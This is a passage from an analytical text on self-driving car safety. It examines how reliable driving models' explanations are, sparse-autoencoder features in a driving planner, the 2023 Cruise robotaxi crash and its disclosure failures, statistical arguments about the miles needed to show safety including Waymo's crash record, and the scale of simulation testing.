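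It would also have missed the two unsafe paths that matched their explanations. The researchers collected 15 more unsafe paths with reliable explanations from hazardous scenes, and 5 of these also matched their explanations. An explanation can describe a reasonable manoeuvre that the car carries out dangerously.

The method would face two further problems in a real car. Alpamayo produces a new plan every 0.1 seconds, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another of the language models, typically took 3.75 seconds to check one. A faster model that outputs only a probability took about 0.1 seconds but raised 38 false alarms. The figures also come only from explanations that people had already judged reliable. The 50 unreliable explanations accompanied another 8 unsafe paths, and a car on the road would have nobody to filter out such explanations beforehand.

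The researchers tested only one model in one simulator, and Nvidia has since released a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super. One annotator labelled most of the pairs. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so the percentages don't describe ordinary driving. They also never used an alarm to trigger an intervention, so they can't show that acting on one would make the car safer.

### Features inside the network

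Mechanistic interpretability aims to find the network's own internal variables, called features, and the circuits that connect them. Individual neurons are poor candidates for features because a layer can represent more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons must represent red lights, pedestrians and stop signs. It can assign them three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, which works well if they seldom appear together. Each neuron then responds to more than one of the three, so its value alone doesn't show which is present.

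A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations x as

x ≈ Dz

where each column of D is a direction and z gives the amount of each one. Training allows only a few entries of z to be non-zero at a time, so that each scene becomes a short list of features. Researchers then look at the scenes in which a feature is strongest and guess what it represents.

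Gagvani and colleagues applied this method to a driving model they had built for the purpose. It receives one front camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight. The model encodes the motion and instruction as a single list of 384 numbers, then updates the list with information from the image in four stages. It turns the final list into 50 candidate five-second paths and selects the one with the lowest predicted error. This design is convenient for research because everything the planner uses passes through those 384 numbers. The model also performed well for its size. Trained on 250,000 samples from a public Waymo dataset, it produced paths that were on average 1.40 metres from the human driver's, compared with 1.48 to 1.50 metres for three similar models.

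Gagvani and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the list after each stage, with 384 possible features and at most 24 active at once. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), which appeared three months earlier, also describes the technique for end-to-end driving models, though Gagvani and colleagues believe they were the first to use it on them. The earlier paper describes a dictionary with more features than the layer has dimensions, because networks often store more concepts than they have neurons. Gagvani and colleagues' dictionary has no more features than dimensions, so some features may still mix several concepts.

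Features that tended to be active together formed four groups, corresponding to left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. The route instruction was one of the model's inputs, so the groups' 98.3% accuracy in identifying it is less impressive than it sounds. To find out how much the features depended on the camera, the researchers combined 9,000 images with different instructions and motion histories. The image, including its interactions with the other inputs, accounted for about 33% of the variation, and the instruction and past motion alone accounted for the rest.

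They then used an image-editing program to produce 615 altered scenes, for example by turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian, and kept the other inputs the same. In one scene, a red light strongly changed a few features, and the planned path changed from driving on to stopping. Some edits went wrong, including one that added a stop sign and deleted several parked cars.

To test for causes directly, the researchers increased one feature at a time, converted the features back into the list of 384 numbers and ran the rest of the planner. One feature increased braking in all 64 scenes where they tried it, even though it belonged to the group for fast straight driving. The researchers therefore couldn't tell what the feature represented from its effect on the car.

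The most important test combined the two interventions. If a feature represents red lights and makes the car stop for them, it should become stronger when a light turns red, and strengthening it by hand should increase braking. Across the features that responded most to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, the two effects had the expected relationship in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between them was only 0.17. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some features respond to a visible change but don't translate cleanly into braking.

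Observing which features accompany an action was no better a guide to their effects. Features that were normally more active during braking increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. The direction of a feature's association with braking matched the direction of its effect for 57% of features. For the sharpness of a curve, the two matched for only 40%.

The features had some practical use. A small add-on that used them to correct the scores of the 50 candidate paths reduced the error of the selected path by 3.44%. The same add-on reduced the error by 2.74% when it used the original 384 numbers instead, so most of the gain didn't depend on finding readable features.

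All these tests were open-loop, and the researchers studied features rather than complete circuits, in a single-camera model far smaller than Alpamayo. Their method can show that a particular internal change causes braking, which an explanation in words alone can't do. Investigators can't yet use it to determine why this model braked, let alone why a commercial model failed to brake.

### Testing instead of explaining

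Given results like these, some researchers would rather judge a car by what it does. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Wired in 2018 that it would be a disaster if regulators insisted on explanations of how AI systems work. He thought a self-driving car that had far fewer accidents than human drivers was a good thing even if nobody quite knew how it drove. Doctors similarly prescribe some drugs that have passed clinical trials although nobody fully understands how they work. A bad explanation can also give people false confidence, as ORION's text would have done for anyone who checked only whether it agreed with the driving.

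Tests reveal little about situations unlike the ones tested, and brittle software can fail in those situations. Someone who knew that a network had learned to detect orange shirts could predict its failures before a test exposed them. A low crash rate also doesn't help an engineer decide what to change after a particular crash. These are good reasons to want explanations, but the available ones aren't reliable enough to replace testing.

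Explaining a model and testing its behaviour also overlap, because the most informative experiments on explanations were themselves behavioural tests. Researchers changed a word, an object or an internal feature and measured how the path changed. Investigators could do the same with a recorded crash. If FSD sets off at a red light in the recording but stays put once an engineer edits out the car pulling away beside it, that car was probably the cause. The engineer would not need to interpret the model's weights. The test requires the exact software version and the original sensor data, which outsiders would have to obtain from the company. It also requires someone to suspect the neighbouring car. Heat maps and internal features could help here even when they prove nothing, because they can suggest which of the many possible changes to try.

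## The Cruise crash in San Francisco, 2023

A Cruise robotaxi ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Investigators could trace most of what its software had done from the logs of its separate stages, as they had in Tempe. General Motors owned most of Cruise, which had run driverless cars in the city since 2021. A human driver hit the woman first and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The empty robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled forward with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

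Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent looked for technical causes. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and the public version of its analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from both reports and judged the car's design much more harshly.

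### The eight seconds before the impact

The robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi on the right. After the light turned green, a woman on the far side of the junction entered the crosswalk against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The table combines figures from Exponent and Koopman.

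| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 |
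| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again | Up to 7.7 |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The robotaxi's software had tracked the woman for 30 seconds before she stepped into the road, and it labelled her correctly. It predicted that she would leave its lane before the car arrived, and she did. While she was still in the lane, the car accelerated towards her, gaining about 8 mph.

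About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi's impact, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan became consistent with a collision between them. But the planner checked these paths only against the robotaxi's own, so it did not account for that possibility. It predicted that neither would enter the robotaxi's lane, and the robotaxi kept accelerating. The robotaxi moved slightly to the right within its lane, possibly to give the woman room.

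Checking for collisions between other road users would take little extra computing, since 30 nearby road users form only 435 pairs. False alarms, which had troubled Uber, would probably be a bigger problem, because people in a city often walk or drive towards each other's paths and then stop in time.

After the Nissan hit her, the woman tumbled over its hood and roof for about 1.7 seconds. The robotaxi's software began to lose track of her within the first second, perhaps because she no longer looked or moved like someone walking. It recognised her as a pedestrian intermittently until 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, but it finally braked because it detected an unidentified object in the space ahead. Koopman calls this the "vanishing pedestrian" problem. A person whom the software has just tracked into a collision a few feet away must still be nearby, even if the tracker can't find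 her. Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe, where it discarded a pedestrian's history whenever it changed her label.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian if the software had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, when she landed about 6.5 metres ahead. The software commanded braking 0.53 seconds after that, and the car slowed by only half a mile per hour before it hit her. Braking in time would have required an instant reaction, which is difficult even for a computer.

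Slowing down earlier would have been less demanding. By a rough calculation from the speeds in the table, if the car had held 15 mph once the woman stopped in the next lane, it would have been about 10 metres from her when she landed. It could then have stopped in time even with the same half-second delay.

### Why the car moved off again

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision according to what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. It treated any object other than a vehicle as a possible person, so the loss of the label "pedestrian" did not affect its response at this stage. After a frontal collision with a person, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay where it was. After a side collision, which the software ranked as less severe, the car was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane.

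The software estimated where the impact occurred from the tracked positions of nearby objects just before it happened. By then the woman was lying close to the front of the car, whose body blocked the lidar's view of everything but one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car and selected the pullover.

The car was already in the outermost lane, with only a cycle lane between it and the kerb. However, its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software calculated that the car still had to move. The car set off 0.05 seconds after stopping. Exponent identifies the false side impact as the root cause of this movement and the map error as a contributing factor. With a correct map, the car would already have met the pullover's location requirement.

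A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The traction control came on 3.8 seconds after the impact because her body was resisting the car's motion. Two seconds later, the left rear wheel's rotation differed so much from that of the other wheels that the software put the car into a degraded state, a mode for cars with a malfunction, and began to stop it. Stopping took another three seconds. Exponent describes the stop as immediate, but Koopman points out that the mode was designed to slow the car gradually.

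According to Luu, a software engineer who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the diagnostic system wrongly reported a failed wheel speed sensor while the wheel was spinning on the woman's leg. Without this false diagnosis, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop. It stopped after 20 feet by luck, since the software never recognised that someone was under the car.

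### How the minimal risk condition became the hazard

Cruise told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the car had been trying to reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state. Pulling over is often a sensible way to do this. After a minor collision with another car, it clears the lane and makes a second crash less likely. Stalled Cruise cars had also drawn strong criticism for blocking San Francisco streets, and Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the design.

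Pulling over is safe only if the software has located everyone nearby, and it is least likely to have done so just after a collision. People may be lying down, partly hidden or under the car, positions that probably appear rarely in its training data. A car that moves when it shouldn't can drag someone, which is much worse than blocking a lane and possibly being hit by other traffic because it stayed put unnecessarily.

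If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, moving makes sense only when the chance that someone is under the car is below about one in 10,000. An estimate anywhere near that low isn't justified when the car has just hit an unidentified object that its own software treats as a possible person.

Waiting briefly for remote assistance might have prevented the dragging. In Koopman's reconstruction, remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was already pulling over. A message Cruise's chief operating officer sent the next morning suggests they connected only after the car had moved. In both accounts, the software did not wait for them. Koopman recommends that the software wait for remote assistance, and that no car move after a collision until its software has located every pedestrian who was nearby, including anyone who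 might be underneath. Some cars would then block traffic for longer, and a remote assistant may not always have a camera view that shows whether the car can move safely.

### Ordinary events in an unplanned combination

In a meeting on 3 October, DMV officials asked whether the robotaxi should have anticipated the other driver's crash. In messages transcribed in Luu's notes, Cruise's vice president for global government affairs later complained that the DMV tended to ask "insane hypotheticals", and the deputy general counsel agreed that "insane hypothetical is absolutely right". The scenario had happened the night before, and Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called it an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

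The crash involved a rare combination of mostly ordinary events. People cross against the signal and get stuck halfway, drivers fail to brake for them, trackers lose objects, a car's body blocks the view of its own sensors, and maps contain errors. A team could test 100 such events one at a time, but there are more than a billion ways to choose six of them, even before allowing for differences in timing and position. Such combinations make a state space intractable in practice, even when each event is familiar.

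Engineers would also underestimate the risk if they multiplied the separate probabilities of these events, because some of the events make others more likely. The Nissan's impact left the woman on the ground, where the robotaxi's body hid her from its lidar, and as a result the robotaxi wrongly registered a side impact. An error in locating impacts may be very rare across all collisions but likely when a person is lying in front of the bumper.

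Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that this fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles by the time of the crash. At those rates, the chance of encountering the problem in five million miles is between 5% and 39%, so the company could easily have driven that far without discovering it. But a fleet of 950 cars, each driving 40,000 miles a year, would average between one case every two or three years and almost four cases a year.

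Developers don't have to foresee each combination for the software to respond reasonably. A driver who sees a person struck in the next lane can brake without predicting where she will land. Software could likewise slow the car after any nearby collision, and keep it still after it hits anything the software can't identify. Such rules apply to many combinations that nobody has listed, though they cause some unnecessary delays.

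### The other driver and the car's design

Cruise attributed the robotaxi's collision to the hit-and-run driver, whose Nissan launched the woman into the path of a car that "unavoidably struck her". Considerable evidence supports this account. The robotaxi had a green light and stayed below the 25 mph limit. Police found the Nissan's driver most at fault, though they also cited the woman for a violation. Exponent estimated that a typical driver takes two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and more than another second to stop from the robotaxi's speed. The robotaxi hit the woman 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, so a human driver would probably have hit her too.

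Koopman accepts that the crash would not have happened without the Nissan's driver, but he argues that other people's mistakes are a normal part of driving and that a robotaxi has to respond to them reasonably. He also objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. In his view, Exponent excuses the car for accelerating towards a pedestrian because its software can predict precisely that she will be gone, but compares the car with a human driver when it brakes late. He adds that accelerating towards her may have broken a California law that requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as necessary for the pedestrian's safety. Cruise could reply that she had left the lane well before the car arrived.

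Exponent's own figures cast doubt on the claim that the collision was unavoidable. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have stopped in time even if it had commanded braking more than two seconds after the Nissan hit the woman. Yet it also concludes that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. These statements are hard to reconcile unless Exponent expected the software to need about two seconds to react. The collision was probably unavoidable for a typical human driver but avoidable for a computer that had tracked both the woman and the Nissan from the start.

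The strongest criticism of the car concerns what it did after it stopped. Exponent acknowledges that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. It found no broken hardware and no software faults that could have contributed, so the dragging resulted from a functional insufficiency in the design. Koopman has no doubt that the dragging made the woman's injuries much worse. But the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith warns in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" is an unfairly incomplete summary, because it leaves out the person who struck her and fled.

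### The disclosure failure and the recall

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with regulators that day, staff played or tried to play a video that showed it, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The company also left it out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. Its communications team kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even after its senior members knew otherwise.

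Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to deceive regulators, though it did not interview the regulators. Smith argues that Cruise clearly misled the public and at some point began doing so intentionally.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide. Vogt resigned, the company dismissed nine executives, and in December it laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Koopman thinks Cruise had to shut down its service mainly because of how it communicated, and less because of the crash itself.

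On 2 November, Cruise filed a recall covering 950 driverless systems. The defect was that a car might pull over when it should stay still, particularly after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise said the car would have remained stationary on 2 October if it had been running the updated collision detection software. The filing describes no change to how the software anticipated crashes between other road users or how soon it braked. The filing also states that the car "braked aggressively" before contact, but in Koopman's timeline the hard braking began only after the impact.

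NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2023 into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians in general. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency found five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries, and the car had taken some avoiding action in all five. NHTSA closed the case on 14 January 2025, citing the recall and Cruise's closure, without stating whether the cars had been careful enough.

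## How many miles would prove a car safe

Besides investigating individual crashes, regulators and researchers can judge a fleet by comparing its overall crash rate with that of human drivers. The comparison requires a great deal of driving, because human drivers rarely have serious crashes.

### The mileage calculation

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study from the RAND Corporation, calculated how much driving it would take. They started with the most favourable case, a fleet that never kills anyone. If a car has a probability F of a fatal failure in each mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. When n is large enough to bring this chance down to 5%, a clean record supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below F. For any confidence level C, the distance is

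n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

Kalra and Paddock used the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With F = 0.0000000109 and C = 0.95, n is about 275 million miles. At this confidence level, n is roughly 3/F, or three times the average distance between deaths.

The answer has barely changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10, which makes n about 272 million miles. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives a national rate of 1.02 for that half-year, which would raise n to 294 million, although first-half rates tend to be lower than full-year rates. The answer varies more between states. Arizona's 2025 rate of 1.50 gives 200 million miles, and Massachusetts' rate of 0.57 gives 526 million.

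Each death raises the number of miles required. At the 2025 national rate, a fleet with one death would need 431 million miles to support the same claim, and a fleet with two would need 572 million.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate, rather than just show that the rate is below a limit. A count of x deaths has a standard error of about √x, so a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96/√x of the estimate on either side. For this margin to be 20%, x must be about 96. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles.

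Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers can take even longer. If H is the human rate and λ is the fleet's true rate, the distance is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the risk of wrongly declaring the fleet safer, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers, n is about 11 billion miles. The table shows the shorter distances needed for more common events.

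| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, or about 22 million miles a year. The fleet would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not demonstrate their cars' safety by test-driving them before release. Waymo has since built up its mileage by carrying passengers, so the public had begun to share the risk before Waymo had its record.

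### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. It had reported 170.7 million by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so it drove more than a third of the total in the next six months.

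Waymo's researchers published two peer-reviewed comparisons of its cars with human drivers, one in 2024 covering 7.1 million miles and one in 2025 covering 56.7 million. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites the first as finding an 80% reduction in injury crashes. The second found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo now updates the analysis on its website using the same methods.

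The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo then weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there, because crowded districts have more crashes. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a single national average would be misleading.

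The benchmark also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi fleet's record includes every collision involving one of its cars, whoever caused it, so it is fairer to compare it with the rate of vehicles in crashes. Nationally, that rate is 3.3 vehicles per million miles, compared with 1.9 crashes.

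The next table shows the results to June 2026. The crash counts are derived from Waymo's published reductions. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from those counts assuming the benchmark is exact, which is reasonable because it is based on billions of miles.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from average drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
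| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

On city streets like those where Waymo has driven, chance can't plausibly explain any of the three differences between Waymo and the average driver there. The serious-injury figure is the least precise, because each additional crash would lower the reduction by almost two percentage points. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and it marks the case "unknown" if it doesn't have one. But even if three more serious crashes came to light, the reduction would be about 90%.

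The improvement varies by type of crash. Average drivers would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars were in 15. For crashes with pedestrians the figures are 93 and 7, and for cyclists 65 and 9. The difference is smaller for rear-end collisions, at 169 and 88, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car has few ways to keep the driver behind from hitting it. Jang studied crashes from all the companies that report to NHTSA and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle.

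Some categories still have too few crashes to support a conclusion. In head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, for example, Waymo had 9 where average drivers would have had 13, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles to find a statistically significant difference. Its tally includes three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. The national average would produce about three deaths over the same distance. This comparison is rough because deaths per mile and vehicles in fatal crashes per mile are different measures, and the national rate includes freeways. It still shows why a drop from 58 serious crashes to 3 isn't enough to establish whether deaths also fell.

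Waymo has other reasons to expect fewer deaths. Its cars don't speed, and they have no human driver who might be drunk or texting. When its researchers simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are good grounds for optimism, but the simulation results depend on the company's own model of what would have happened.

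A large reduction in deaths could become measurable fairly soon. Suppose Waymo's true death rate is 80% below the national average. Over 572 million miles, we would expect about 6.3 deaths at the national rate and about 1.3 at Waymo's. Two or fewer deaths would be enough to show an improvement, and Waymo would have about an 87% chance of that result. Waymo says it drives over 4 million miles a week, so it would reach 572 million around the end of 2027. If its cars were only 20% safer, the 11 billion miles needed to show it would take more than 50 years at the same pace. Kalra and Paddock's most discouraging figures apply to fleets that are only slightly safer than human drivers.

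### Unreported crashes and empty cars

Companies have to report even minor robotaxi crashes to NHTSA, whereas human drivers often don't report theirs. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes with vehicles or fixed objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Comparing all of Waymo's reported crashes with police records of human crashes would make Waymo look far worse than it is, so its analysis focuses on crashes that caused injuries or set off airbags.

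Drivers fail to report some injury crashes too, so Waymo raises its human injury benchmark to allow for the 32% that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. This national estimate may be wrong for Waymo's cities. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower than the benchmark instead of 82%. Waymo applies no such correction to serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those two comparisons than they should.

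Robotaxis also have an advantage unrelated to how they drive, because they often have nobody inside to hurt. Jang found that the car was empty in 52% of driverless crashes. Among crashes serious enough to compare with human ones, someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes, 44% of those with someone in the driverless car, and 66% of human crashes. Empty cars thus accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

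Multiplying Waymo's injury rate by 44/28 gives a rough estimate of what it would be if every car were occupied. That rate is still about 72% below the benchmark, or about 59% below if the correction for unreported crashes is also removed. The estimate is rough because Jang's sample includes other companies, and trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route and time of day. Waymo's best reply is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and its rate of airbag crashes is also 82% below the benchmark.

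### Analyses from outside the company

Waymo chose the methods, and its staff ran most of these comparisons. Other researchers can check much of the work, because the crash reports are compulsory and Waymo publishes its data.

The largest outside analysis is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Waymo's website quotes an IIHS executive under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners", but the three researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count. They read the written accounts of 736 crashes from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring damage to the cars' expensive sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

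After these exclusions, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The comparison group of human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Deciding which crashes to exclude is subjective, but the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 140 Waymo crashes for its true rate to match that of human drivers.

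IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own result. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result is almost uninformative because it covers only about 555,000 miles, over which average drivers would have been in roughly two crashes. San Francisco's reduction may be smaller partly because Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with human driving across the wider urban area, without weighting it towards the busy districts where Waymo's cars spend much of their time.

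Even this study depends on Waymo, which supplied the mileage it voluntarily publishes and wrote the crash accounts that the researchers read. Jang gave such accounts to a language model and compared its answers with the coded fields in the same reports. In 18% of crashes where an airbag had deployed, the account didn't mention it and the model classified the crash as too minor to report. Teoh and colleagues avoided that error by using the airbag field, but they couldn't check for every omission this way.

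Insurance claims are another way to measure safety, and they can include crashes that nobody reported to the police. In a study of 25.3 million miles with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with recent car models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage. The claims are an independent kind of data, but the team was not fully independent because Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the study.

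Other companies publish too little mileage data for anyone to calculate comparable rates, and Waymo's results don't show how safe their cars are. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless operation in San Francisco with human ride-hail driving and found that Waymo had a lower crash rate and Cruise a significantly higher one. The comparison covered only about a million miles or less for each company.

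### Whether the average driver is the right standard

The human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than this average is better than nothing but still an unacceptable standard. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows how they change the present situation, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover.

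Under a stricter standard than the average driver, it would take more miles to show that the cars have a lower death rate. According to a figure Kalra and Paddock cite, alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. Removing those deaths from the 2025 benchmark without changing the mileage would lower the rate to about 0.65 deaths per 100 million miles and raise the no-failure distance to about 460 million miles. Waymo's cars would probably still show fewer injury crashes under the stricter standard, because their rate is 82% below the average driver's, and a human could drive considerably better than average and still be less safe than they are.

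### New software, new cities and freeways

Waymo's figures combine every software version it has used without a driver. The company points out that recent versions account for most of the miles, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. Researchers also combine several manufacturers' systems when they study automatic braking. But pooling can hide a decline in safety. If the latest tenth of Waymo's miles came from a release that doubled the injury rate, the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to about 80%, well within its confidence interval.

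Waymo could notice such a release by examining that release's miles separately. In 4 million miles, about a week's driving, average drivers would be in 15 injury crashes and Waymo's cars usually in about three, so a release as bad as an average driver would soon stand out. Showing that a release was better than average drivers at avoiding serious injuries would take about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, or three to four weeks. For deaths, it would take more than a year. If Waymo updates its software more often than that, no single version can drive enough miles to show whether its death rate is better than average.

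The benchmark for human drivers changes from place to place. Some evidence suggests that Waymo's performance carries over between cities. Its injury rate is 84% below the local benchmark in Austin and 87% below it in Atlanta, where it has driven far less than in Phoenix. In Atlanta it has had no serious-injury crash in 8.6 million miles, but an average driver would have about a 15% chance of doing the same. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the record provides no evidence about driving on snow.

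Freeways are another gap in the evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, and Waymo didn't drive on them without a human driver during the IIHS study. Waymo has since driven a limited number of freeway miles but leaves them out of its comparison. Higher speeds lengthen stopping distances and make crashes more severe, so a low crash rate on city streets is weak evidence of safety on freeways.

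### Rare situations within a good average

A fleet's crash rate adds up its performance in every kind of situation:

rate = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + …

Each p is how often a situation arises per mile, and each r is the probability that the car crashes in it. If p is small enough, even an r of 1 adds little to the total crashes per mile.

Suppose a situation arises once every 20 million miles, and the software injures someone every time, while human drivers do so once in 1,000 times. Over 271 million miles, this would cause about 14 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes. Eliminating those crashes would improve the overall reduction by little more than one percentage point. The cars would still be much safer than people overall, despite being 1,000 times as likely to injure someone in this situation. Waymo's record is therefore compatible with the specific faults behind its recalls in 2025 and 2026.

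Someone who reads the individual crash reports may spot such a pattern long before it affects the average. This works less well for dangerous behaviour that usually does no harm. A car may fail to stop for school buses hundreds of times before a child steps out, and until then those failures don't appear in the crash count.

The errors of a fleet are also less independent than those of human drivers, because a software fault is present in every car that runs the same version. If an unusual event affects a whole city, many cars may make the same mistake on the same day. The confidence intervals above don't allow for this, because they assume that crashes occur independently and at a steady rate.

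To test one situation directly, engineers can apply Kalra and Paddock's first formula to encounters instead of miles. They need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a car fails in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. If the situation arises once every million miles, Waymo's fleet will meet it about four times a week and need more than 14 years to reach 3,000 encounters. The encounters would also have to be representative, which is hard to ensure with brittle software. Waiting for rare situations on the road takes too long, so developers create them in simulation, where they can repeat and vary them thousands of times.

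## Searching for failures in simulation

A driving simulator calculates, in steps of a fraction of a second, how the road and surrounding traffic would respond to a car's driving software. Simulated tests put nobody at risk, but engineers can run only a tiny share of the situations a car could meet, so they have to choose carefully which ones to test.

### How many runs one manoeuvre needs

Suppose a car in the next lane cuts in front of a robotaxi. Eight numbers describe this event reasonably well: the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them, how quickly the other car moves across, how hard it then brakes, the distance to the next vehicle ahead, the grip of the road and the visibility. If each number can take ten values, there are 100 million combinations. At ten seconds a run, testing them all would require about 32 years of simulated driving for this one kind of event.

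A thousand computers working at normal speed could finish in 12 days. But if the engineers add four more numbers, perhaps for a bend, a slope and the position and speed of a motorcycle, the same computers would need more than 300 years. Testing only ten values of each number also leaves wide gaps. Speeds between 10 and 30 metres per second would be over 2 metres per second apart, and brittle software can fail at a speed between two at which it passes.

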